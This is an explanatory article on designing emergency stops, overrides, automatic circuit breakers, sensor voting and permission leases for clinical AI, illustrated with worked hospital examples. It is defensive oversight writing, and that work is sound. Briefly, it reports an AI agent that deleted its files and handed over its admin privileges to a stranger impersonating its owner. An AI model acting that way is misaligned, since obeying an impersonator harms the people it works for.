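# Emergency stops and overrides for clinical AI: how to keep them fast, visible and usable

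## What it means to stop a clinical AI system in an emergency

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to raise alerts, score patients' risk, write notes, draft orders and, in some devices, adjust treatment. An emergency stop for such a system, popularly called a "kill switch", is an action that immediately suppresses its outputs or actions across a defined scope, which may be a single patient or a whole hospital. Clinical AI works through people, protocols and other software, all of which can carry on after the model has stopped. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares the switch with the red button beside a factory machine, but the comparison is limited because a factory machine stands in one place.

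Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts an example from Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. During the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

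This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the magazine article as its only report. It is unclear from the account whether the woman had sepsis. The flag may well have been right and the fluids still wrong for her, because the danger lay in the protocol attached to the flag. Switching off the model mid-argument would probably have changed little, because one nurse had already told another to act on the alert. Hart's refusal held back the treatment, but settling the matter required a physician, who could write a different order.

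### What a stop has to reach

A hospital can easily hide an alert or a risk score on a screen, but staff may already be acting on it, and a rule may require them to. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. An emergency stop in such a hospital has to suspend that requirement as well as the alerts.

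In February 2026 Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, released AI Charting, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinician's note. The hospital can withhold a draft that nobody has signed. A signed note is harder to withdraw because it is part of the record and other clinicians will rely on it. Stopping the software doesn't change the signed note, so someone has to find and correct it.

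The same Epic feature also queues up orders based on the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*. The danger of a queued order depends on what checks it must pass before it reaches the patient. At UCHealth in Colorado, the AI can prebuild an order but a clinician must click "accept", according to UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, in a Becker's report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). UCHealth's AI agents, programs that plan and act without a person starting each interaction, have no access to ordering. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes a design that would allow more, sorting an agent's actions by risk into those it may execute automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those it must escalate. An emergency stop would have to block the automatic actions before they leave the system.

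Stopping a clinical AI system can't recall a message that has already reached a patient. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston health system, clinicians review and edit AI-drafted notes about test results before sharing them, so a stop can still keep a draft from reaching the patient (Memorial Hermann, 2026). Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a stenting procedure and give them instructions. If Sofiya gave a patient the wrong instructions, stopping it would protect the next patient on the list, but a nurse would need to call the first.

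The hardest case is a device that adjusts treatment by itself. According to FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a physiologic closed-loop device as one in which sensors measure something such as blood pressure or depth of anesthesia, an algorithm compares it with a target, and an actuator changes the delivery of a drug or of energy. Such devices need not use AI, but they show why stopping can be dangerous, since a patient whose blood pressure depends on an infusion may be worse off if the infusion simply stops. Designers therefore specify a fallback mode, which RegDesk, a regulatory-affairs company, describes as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating.

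### How far a stop extends

A stop may apply to one output, one patient, one ward, one hospital or every customer of a vendor. Wider stops are usually controlled by people further from the bedside. A nurse can dismiss one alert, the hospital's IT staff can turn a feature off for a ward, and generally only the vendor can withdraw a model everywhere.

A stop that is too narrow leaves other patients exposed. If the sepsis software in Nevada had been prompting fluids for every dialysis patient, Hart's refusal would have protected only one of them. A stop that is too wide removes outputs that were doing some good. Wider stops matter more as hospitals turn on many functions at once. *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system Parkview turned on 18 generative AI features for all its providers in October 2025. Its monthly use rose from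 about 60,000 tokens, the units of text such models process, to 3 million by January 2026. No single hospital can stop a fault in the most widely used algorithms everywhere they run. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, who found racial bias in some algorithms used in patient care, told Scientific American that such tools screen 100 to 150 million people a year.

Safety engineers decide in advance what an emergency stop will affect. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, uses the term "span of control" for the predetermined section of machinery that a stop device governs. It also requires a design in which the person deciding to press the button need not consider the effects. If a hospital had not defined what a stop covers, a clinician would have to work that out during the emergency.

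### Override, emergency stop, hard stop and bypass

People who write about hospitals, software and chemical plants use these four terms in conflicting ways, and the confusion affects what they recommend.

An override is a clinician's decision to act against one AI output for one patient while the system keeps running. Overrides are routine. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%), most often because they would repeat the measurement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision, so a high rate does not prove that staff are careless. It also does not prove that the system should be shut down.

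An emergency stop acts on the system. Under the ISO standard, a single human action starts it, it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it (engineers call this latching), and the reset must not itself restart the machine. European law also distinguishes overriding from stopping. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, one clause of the human-oversight rule for high-risk AI provides for people to disregard, override or reverse an output. The next clause provides for them to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

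The term "hard stop" can refer to a control on the clinician or on the AI. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard-stop alert as one that either prevents the user from taking an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. A doctor may get one when ordering a dangerous drug combination. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a vendor's guide, uses "Global Hard Stop" for a control that halts all of a model's output. A hospital committee that asks for "more hard stops" to control an AI system could therefore get more restrictions on its clinicians instead.

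The term "bypass" comes from the process industries, where it means deliberately and temporarily disabling a protective function, for instance to repair a sensor while the plant runs. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* lists "override" as a synonym. Because a bypass removes protection, the industry standard, as quoted by the engineering website Instrumentation Tools, requires authorization, a log entry, a time limit and compensating measures. The manual shutdown must also keep working throughout. These rules suit a bypass, but a hospital that applied them to its emergency stop because both are called an "override" would slow down a control that has to be fast.

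Much clinical AI is itself protective, which complicates the idea of an emergency stop. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians alerts and recommendations, has been associated with cuts of as much as 81% in inpatient medication errors, even though clinicians may override more than 90% of its alerts. Switching off such a system is an emergency stop that also bypasses a safeguard. People who picture a rogue agent will therefore want a different amount of procedure around the switch than people who picture a missing allergy warning.

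### Stop time and exposure

Stop time runs from the first sign of trouble until no further AI output can affect a patient. It is a sum of five parts:

stop time = noticing + deciding + getting authority + spreading the command + clearing the queue

Clinicians can be slow to notice a problem even when the sign is in plain view. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares clinicians who supervise automated decisions with airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots shifted pilots' work from flying to monitoring and introduced new errors, including missed warnings and over-trust. Omissions are especially hard to see, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, because a fluent note that leaves out an allergy looks like any other note.

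Deciding whether to stop the system means judging whether a bad output is an isolated error or a sign that the system is failing. The same review proposes that hospitals set triggers for a pause in advance, such as one serious error attributable to the system. It also notes that the evidence it examined includes no evaluation of how well its measures reduce harm.

Getting authority means waiting for someone who is allowed to approve the stop. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that the people who oversee an AI system must have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. If they have only one, the stop is still delayed. The command then has to reach every workstation, phone and connected service that shows or uses the AI's output. Finally, someone or something has to clear what the AI had already queued, and half-finished actions cause further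 problems.

The number of outputs that get through in the meantime is the exposure:

exposure = outputs per hour × stop time in hours

In this hypothetical example, two hospitals run the same AI, which produces 120 outputs an hour. The only difference is that a clinician at Hospital A may stop it immediately, while Hospital B requires an approval that takes most of a working day.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
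|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Deciding | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Getting authority | 0 | 5 hours 59 minutes |
| Spreading the command | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Clearing the queue | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stop time | 1 minute | 6 hours |
| Exposure | 2 outputs | 720 outputs |

The wait for approval accounts for 718 of Hospital B's 720 outputs. Speeding up the network would therefore prevent at most two. Even if the network were ten times slower, so that the stop command took 200 seconds to spread, only six more outputs would get through.

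The six hours are an assumption, but committee approval could easily take that long. According to *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review, the AI governance committee at UCI Health in California includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, legal counsel and operational leaders. That committee vets new tools and may have no part in stopping one. A hospital that did send its stops through such a group would have to wait for several busy people to be available.

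The result would reverse if the approver were on duty and answered within seconds, or if nobody needed to approve, because the network would then be the bottleneck. At Hospital A, the same tenfold slowdown would then raise the stop time from one minute to four and the exposure from two outputs to eight. Software that picks up new settings only at a nightly restart would be far worse, and so would a tablet that keeps showing a stored score while offline. A delay in noticing the fault can matter more than all of these. If the first signs went unrecognized for two weeks, more than 40,000 outputs would get through before anybody asked for permission to stop the system.

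Exposure also counts every output, though most may be harmless. If one in twenty were wrong, Hospital B would let through 36 wrong outputs, and clinicians would catch some of them. The formula works poorly for devices because it counts a wrong infusion rate as one output, no matter how long the pump runs at that rate.

There are three main positions on who or what should stop the AI: any clinician, an automatic mechanism that needs no human decision, or a named authority. Their supporters disagree about whether confirmation steps protect patients or delay the stop, whether staff can record their reasons afterwards, and whether patients are safer once the AI is off. They also disagree about whether a rarely used stop stays fast and visible, and whether law and liability leave clinicians free to use it without fear of retaliation.

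## The case for a one-action stop that any clinician can use

One reason to give every clinician the stop is that those at the bedside see the trouble first. A wrong alert looks the same as a right one on a dashboard in the informatics office, but the nurse beside the patient can compare the alert with the person in the bed, as Adam Hart did in Nevada when he saw the dialysis catheter. If that nurse must persuade somebody else before the software stops, the other person has to judge a patient they cannot see, and the software keeps producing output while they talk. Every further approval lengthens the wait, which accounted for nearly all the exposure in the earlier example of two hospitals.

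Some evidence from outside hospitals supports this view. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of harm from the AI Incident Database for *The Law of Stop* (2026). Nobody stopped the AI in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. When the harm came from information, such as a biased risk score, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. When the AI moved a vehicle or a robot, there was usually no technical means to intervene. Most clinical AI produces information, so giving more people authority to stop it might help hospitals more than a better switch would. However, the incidents come from every field, and it is easier in hindsight to decide that somebody could have stopped a system.

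Perez also imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. A temporary nurse on a first night shift would be in a similar position if the hospital required an administrator's login to stop its AI.

### The industrial model

The 1996 edition of ISO's emergency-stop standard for factory machinery required a stop device at every operator's station, within easy reach of the operator "and others who may need to operate" it. ISO also specified that measures against accidental presses should not make the device harder to reach.

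A confirmation box would break the ISO standard's single-action rule. The current edition, from 2015, also requires the stop to work at all times and in every operating mode, and to take priority over all other functions, except that it must not impair other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, may therefore have to stay on while everything around it stops.

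Each stop device covers the whole machine by default. Designers may divide the machine into sections if stopping all of it would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. When they draw the boundaries, ISO requires them to consider which parts of the machine people can see and whether a hazard would be recognizable. The device must also show what it covers, preferably through its location or a pictogram, so that nobody has to read instructions in an emergency.

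The stop latches, so start commands have no effect until somebody releases the device by hand, and restarting the machine then takes a separate action. If people have pressed several buttons, the 1996 edition requires every one to be released before the machine can run. This protects a worker who still has an arm in the machine when a colleague on the far side sees only idle equipment.

ISO allows an emergency stop to supplement guards and other safeguards but forbids using it to replace them. By the same reasoning, a hospital would still have to test its AI before turning it on, even with an excellent stop button.

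### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Engineers from equipment makers explain the categories in Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*. The last column of this table extends the categories to clinical AI, where the closest equivalent to power is the software's permission to show output or write to the record.

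| Category | What the stop does | Machine example | Clinical AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | Pulling the plug | The hospital's systems reject all output from the AI immediately |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts power | A drive slows a motor before switching it off | The AI's half-made changes are completed or reversed, then it loses access |
| 2 | Brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves power on | A normal pause in production | The hospital mutes the alerts but the AI keeps its access |

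An emergency stop must be either category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which stops the machine under power and then cuts it. The choice depends on a risk assessment. A heavy drum can spin for a long time after it loses power, so it is better to brake it under power first. Clinical software can have the same problem. Suppose an AI agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and has canceled the old order but not yet written the new one. A category 0 stop would leave the patient with neither drug. A category 1 stop would restore the old order or pass the change to a pharmacist, and then cut the agent's access. It would need a short time limit so that the agent could not keep working indefinitely.

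The standard rules out category 2 stops for emergencies because the machine still has power and can restart without any further step. A mute button on a clinical alert has the same weakness, because the AI keeps its access and a timer, a software update or a colleague's click can bring the alerts back.

Medical devices have long had manual stops. A nurse can halt an infusion pump at the pump, and a radiotherapy operator can interrupt the beam from the control desk. The accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, show the danger of a stop that is too easy to undo. After some faults the machine went into a "treatment pause", and the operator could resume by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". "An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine paused after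 five seconds, and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P and the machine paused again. This repeated until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment altogether. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, against about 200 in a typical treatment. Operators had grown used to frequent, harmless malfunctions, so they resumed routinely. A latch on the stop would have forced somebody to find out why the machine had stopped before it could fire again.

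### Designing the bedside control

The button should appear on every AI output and in a fixed place on the patient's chart. Pressing it should send a stop command to a gateway, the software that passes AI output into the health record. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when ordinary software carries it out. Revoking that software's credentials or cutting its connection therefore stops the action whatever the model produces. The hospital controls the gateway, so it would not have to wait for the vendor or rely on the AI to stop itself.

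Machinery standards do not permit touchscreen emergency stops, according to Control Design. They require a physical button, red on a yellow background, with a mushroom-shaped head and no guard over it. In a hospital, an on-screen button is useless when the workstation freezes, but a physical switch at the nurses' station, wired to the gateway, would still work. The expense is easiest to justify for AI that can act before a clinician signs anything.

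A stop button on a tablet or phone may not work if the device loses its network connection. In the 2006 edition of its standard, ISO warned designers of detachable controls to avoid confusion between active and inactive ones. A disconnected device should therefore show its stop button as unavailable, so that a nurse doesn't press it and walk away believing that the AI has stopped.

Any clinician who can open the patient's chart should be able to press the button, including pharmacists, respiratory therapists and temporary staff. Their existing hospital login identifies them, so they shouldn't need to log in again. Some proof of identity is still necessary. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The hospital login would block that kind of impersonation.

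The button should stop the AI before the clinician has to enter a reason. If the reason is required first, the clinician has to diagnose the fault while the AI is still running, even though the same information can be collected a minute later. Some people favor confirmation boxes, and the evidence on them is covered later.

After someone presses stop, the screen should show whether output has actually stopped, not just that the command was sent, because a phone in someone's pocket may still be showing the old alert. A notice should also stay on every affected chart until somebody restarts the system. Otherwise, a doctor who doesn't know the sepsis alert is off may take the lack of an alert to mean that a patient is fine.

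By default, a stop should cover one patient or one ward. ISO's default is the whole machine, but its reasons for dividing machinery apply well to a hospital, where stopping an AI everywhere could create hazards on wards that the clinician pressing the button cannot see. With two buttons, one marked with a bed and the other with a ward, the clinician could choose the scope and stop the AI in one action.

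### One press on a ward

In this hypothetical example, a hospital laboratory changes its reporting units for lactate, which rises in the blood during sepsis. The sepsis software still expects the old units, so it reads a normal value of 1.5 as 13.5. At 2:10 a.m. on a surgical ward with 24 patients, a nurse receives her third sepsis alert in ten minutes. All three patients are awake and comfortable.

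1. She presses the ward button on the third alert. No box opens.
2. The gateway starts rejecting sepsis alerts for the 24 patients. It leaves the allergy and drug-interaction checks running, because those are separate protective functions.
3. The gateway withdraws the three alerts, cancels any pages that have not gone out and holds the unsigned orders for fluids and antibiotics that the alerts had generated. It does not delete them, since one of the patients might turn out to need them. It also suspends the hospital's rule that staff must respond to each alert.
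4. The nurse's screen changes from "Stopping" to "Stopped on 13 of 14 devices". The last device is a tablet with no network connection, and the screen gives its location so that somebody can switch it off.
5. The charge nurse, the on-call doctor and the IT desk receive a message with the nurse's name, the scope of the stop and a list of patients who have had treatment because of a recent alert. One of them has fluid running. The software cannot undo that, so the nurse goes to the bedside.
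6. The ward moves to its fallback, in which nurses check vital signs against a paper sepsis checklist.
7. At 3:40 a.m. IT corrects the units and asks the charge nurse to release the stop. The software stays off until she starts it as a separate step. It then recalculates every score before it sends anything, so the false alerts do not return.

The ward received three alerts in ten minutes. At that rate, it would have received about 12 more if the nurse had needed two approvals, one after the other, that took 20 minutes each. Somebody would have had to leave another patient to respond to each alert, and a tired doctor might have approved fluids that a patient did not need.

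### When nobody presses the button

People may not use an emergency stop even when anyone is allowed to. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people had walked past by the time someone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and McCluskey died ten days later.

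The hazard was visible, the button was marked and nobody needed permission to press it. A hospital that installs an equally good button and lets every clinician use it could see the same result. But the case gives little support for reserving the stop for an official. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was going through the tasks for opening the station when McCluskey fell, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). If the inspector had been the only person allowed to stop the escalator, it would have run for just as long.

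Surveillance footage can't show why the riders didn't press the button. They may not have noticed it or may have thought it was for staff. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, responded with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to note where the buttons are before stepping on.

In July 2026 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the response at about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue is weak evidence for that, and this rescuer was riding the escalator, while the people who passed McCluskey were on the staircase beside it.

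Clinicians have a duty to their patients that passengers do not have to one another, and hospitals can train them. That should help, but pilots also have training, along with authority and a strong personal interest in landing safely. They are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, yet they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. They may expect to recover the approach, just as a nurse may expect the next alert to be a good one.

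A hospital can make nurses more likely to press the stop button by putting it on the alert itself, where they are already looking, and by showing it to new staff on their first day. Regular drills may help too. Even with these measures, a press would be far from certain, so a one-action stop can't be the only protection against a fault that could kill someone within minutes.

### When somebody presses it wrongly

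Letting anyone use a stop also leads to mistakes. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off balance. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. London lets anyone use the controls but fines people who do so without reasonable cause. A hospital has an advantage over both transit systems because its software records who pressed the button, so a reviewer can ask that person about it the next day.

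Supporters of the bedside stop reply that a wrong press should cost very little. A simple comparison shows how far that reply goes. Let *p* be the chance that a press is justified, *h* the harm per minute from a faulty AI, *d* the minutes that approval would add and *c* the harm from a needless stop. Assume that approvers block every wrong press and never refuse a right one, which is generous to them. An immediate stop then does less harm on average when

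p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

If one press in five is justified, an immediate stop is better only when the harm during the delay (*d*) is more than four times the harm from a needless stop (*c*). Limiting the stop's scope and making recovery easy both reduce *c*. In a hospital with 600 patients, a mistaken stop on the 24-bed ward affects one twenty-fifth as many people as a mistaken stop everywhere, and a charge nurse who can restart the software in a minute keeps the interruption short. Approvers who are slow to answer the phone increase *d*, which strengthens the case for an immediate stop.

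This reply fails when a needless stop can seriously harm even one patient. If a patient develops sepsis while the alert is off, restarting the software an hour later does not recover the lost time. How often that would happen depends on how good the AI and the fallback are. With a device that adjusts a drug infusion, the harm could begin within minutes. ISO exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and some treatment devices may belong in that group unless the stop hands control to someone who can run the infusion manually.

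Oil refineries face a similar danger, because an abrupt shutdown can cause a fire or a toxic release. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the power to order one. Stopping a sepsis alert is much more like stopping an escalator than shutting down a refinery, so the case for letting any nurse do it is strong. For a device that controls blood pressure, California's rule may be the better model, provided the qualified person is always within reach.

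A stop that covers only one ward also has a drawback when the nurse is right to press it. The laboratory in the example serves the whole hospital, so her press protects her 24 patients but leaves the other 576 exposed to the same fault until each of their wards discovers it separately. The hospital could let a second ward's press stop the software everywhere, but then mistaken presses on two wards would switch it off for all 600 patients.

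## The case for automatic stops that need no human decision

A program that counts sepsis alerts across the hospital could have caught the lactate fault without waiting for each ward to discover it. If the whole hospital was receiving false alerts at the same rate as the nurse's ward, it would have received 75 in ten minutes. A limit of ten alerts in ten minutes would have stopped the software everywhere after about 80 seconds, even if nobody was watching.

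People who favor automatic stops point first to the limits of human attention. In April 2026 Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, told a conference that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms and other technology tools", and that there are not enough humans to do it anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care argued on the same panel that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in every instance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. He said physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation.

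Neither executive was proposing an automatic stop, but arithmetic supports their opinions. If an AI produces 120 outputs an hour and a careful check takes one minute, checking everything would occupy two people at all times. The escalator passengers and the pilots in the previous section also show that people can fail to act on a danger they can see.

### A safety system separate from the controls

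Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic stops, with equipment called a safety instrumented system. It has a sensor that measures a danger such as high pressure, a logic solver that compares the measurement with a limit, and a final element, often a valve, that brings the plant to a safe state. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the first part of IEC 61511, defines the system to include every device from the sensor to the final element, so good software cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

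*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline in which a section rated to 139 bar feeds one rated to only 48 bar. An ordinary controller adjusts a valve to keep the pressure down. If the pressure reaches 48 bar anyway, a separate system with its own three pressure sensors closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow.

Without this separation, one fault could both cause the danger and hide it. If the controller's sensor stuck at a low reading, the controller would let the pressure climb, and a safety system using the same sensor would do nothing. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) therefore lists the basic control system and the safety system as separate layers of protection. A hospital would make the same mistake if it relied on the sepsis software to check its own scores against the laboratory feed used to calculate them.

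The safety system also has a limited time to act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines this limit as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a response fast enough to reach the safe state within that period, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025). A briefing note from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, discusses a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half that period.

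The InstMC note counts time from when the measurement crosses the limit, because nobody may know when the failure began. This approach suits hospitals better, since a model can drift for weeks before anyone can tell when it went wrong. Suppose a device that controls blood pressure could harm a patient four minutes after a reading crosses its safety limit. Under the half rule, the stop must finish in less than two minutes, and a nurse who is busy with another patient can't guarantee that.

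### How sensors vote

A sensor can miss a real danger, or it can trip when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Plants manage both risks by using several sensors and a voting rule. Either of two sensors can stop the plant under one-out-of-two voting, while two-out-of-three voting requires at least two of three sensors to trip.

Suppose a hospital sets up monitors on its sepsis software. Each monitor misses 10% of real faults and has a 2% chance of tripping needlessly on any given day. If the monitors fail independently, the results are:

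- **One-out-of-two:** The hospital misses a fault only when both monitors miss it, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Either monitor can cause a needless stop, so that chance rises to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% a day.
- **Two-out-of-three:** The hospital misses a fault when at least two monitors miss it, so the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. A needless stop requires two false trips on the same day, so the chance is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

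Real monitors often fail together, for instance because they all read the same laboratory feed. Engineers use β for the share of failures that hit every monitor at once. The last two columns of this table assume that β is 10%.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Needless stops a year | Faults missed (β = 10%) | Needless stops a year (β = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 7.3 | 10% | 7.3 |
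| One-out-of-two | 1% | 14.5 | 1.8% | 13.7 |
| Two-out-of-three | 2.8% | 0.4 | 3.3% | 1.1 |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest faults but nearly doubles the needless stops. Two-out-of-three voting does much better than a single monitor on both counts, at the price of a third monitor. Its weakness is the shared failure. In Ye's formula, the rate of needless trips under two-out-of-three voting is

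6(1 − β)²λ² × repair time + βλ

where λ is the rate for a single sensor. The first part is usually so small that engineers can ignore it, which leaves βλ. Buying more monitors therefore helps less than making them different from one another. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives an approximation for missed trips with the same structure. For a one-out-of-two pair, the chance of a missed trip is about 4/3 of the single sensor's chance squared, plus β times the single sensor's chance.

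Needless stops can also make a system less safe. Ye warns that they erode operators' trust until somebody bypasses the system, and that every restart is another chance for human error. If a hospital's sepsis alerts were shut off 14 times a year for no reason, staff might well disable the monitors. Two-out-of-three voting is probably the better choice there, because the alerts are themselves a safeguard. For an AI agent that writes orders, one-out-of-two may be better, since a needless stop mostly means a doctor has to write the order.

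### The same design in hospital software

In a hospital, the gateway can serve as the final element. Every output must go through it, and it must run outside the model, because an emergency stop must not depend on the AI to carry it out.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a gate of this kind on simulated robots in 1,000 randomized trials. The gate blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions. It was less effective when conditions changed while a robot was working. The robots then continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with every case without the gate. The system's runtime detection rate was 61.3%. Simpler filters that checked actions only in advance blocked forbidden actions just as well. A gate can therefore reliably stop a note-writing AI from ordering drugs, but it needs other information to detect whether a permitted sepsis alert is wrong.

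A circuit breaker is a program that stops the AI when a measured quantity, such as the number of alerts or the error rate, crosses a limit. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes letting repeated overrides, drifting performance, bias against a subgroup or safety events trigger restriction or suspension of the AI.

The limit is hard to choose because a breaker can also stop a healthy system. In the study of blood-pressure alerts described earlier, clinicians overrode about 60% of alerts in ordinary use, so a breaker set at 50% would have shut down the alert at once. Suppose instead that the breaker checks alerts in batches of 20 and trips when clinicians override at least 18. If the normal override rate is 60% and each decision is independent, a batch from a healthy system has a 0.4% chance of tripping it. But at 120 alerts an hour, the breaker checks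 144 batches a day, so it would stop a healthy system about every other day.

Raising the limit to 20 overrides out of 20 would cut needless stops to about two a year, but the breaker would respond more slowly to a real fault. If a fault drove the override rate to 95%, the breaker would take nearly half an hour on average to trip with a limit of 20, while with the lower limit it would usually trip after one ten-minute batch.

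Both the breaker and a manual switch should run inside the hospital. If the stop command goes through the vendor's servers, it won't arrive when the internet connection fails or the vendor has an outage, even though workstations may still be showing stored output. A local switch closes the gateway directly. Either kind of stop should latch, staying in force until someone resets it. Many software circuit breakers restore service automatically after a pause, which would let a faulty sepsis alert return every few minutes.

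### Permission leases

A stop command still has to reach every device, and the offline tablet in the lactate example never received one. A permission lease solves this by making the AI stop by default. The AI may show output or act only for a short period unless it renews its permission, and it must keep renewing to continue. The hospital stops the AI by refusing the next renewal.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving AI agents time-limited permissions, or leases, with shorter leases for riskier permissions. The maximum lease is a constant divided by the permission's risk weight. With a constant of 60 minutes, an agent may hold permission to read data (weight 1) for 60 minutes and permission to write (weight 3) for 20. The server that issued the permission withdraws it when the lease expires. *AI-Paging* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI services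 on communication networks, in which the network removes a service's routing rules when its lease ends. The prototype's log matches each lease to the rules in force, so an engineer can check that no rules stayed in force after the lease ended.

The longest possible stop time is easy to work out. In the worst case, the AI renews its lease just before the hospital decides to stop it, so the full lease still has to run. A device with a slow clock will honor the lease for slightly too long. The last output may then stay on the screen until the next refresh. This gives

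worst-case stop time = lease lifetime + screen refresh + clock error

With a 60-second lease, a screen that refreshes every 10 seconds and a clock error of up to 2 seconds, the AI's output disappears within 72 seconds. An AI that produces 120 outputs an hour would release two or three more in that time. The disconnected tablet meets the same deadline if its software removes expired output without instructions from the network.

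The formula holds only if each lease carries a fixed expiry time. If a device counts 60 seconds from when the lease arrives, any delay in delivery lengthens the time to stop. The formula also covers only the time the command takes to spread, which is one part of the full stop time.

Designers can also count actions instead of minutes. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a lease covers a fixed number of protected actions, however fast the agent works. But an agent that does nothing could hold such a lease for weeks, so a hospital would want a time limit as well, which the proposal allows.

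The main drawback of a lease is that it also stops an AI that is working properly if the AI can't reach the server to renew the lease before it expires. Suppose a hospital's network has fifty 20-second faults, ten 5-minute faults and one 2-hour fault in a year, and the AI renews each lease well before it expires.

| Lease lifetime | Worst-case stop time | Outputs released meanwhile | Needless stops a year |
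|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute 12 seconds | 2 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 12 seconds | 20 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours 12 seconds | 480 | 0 |

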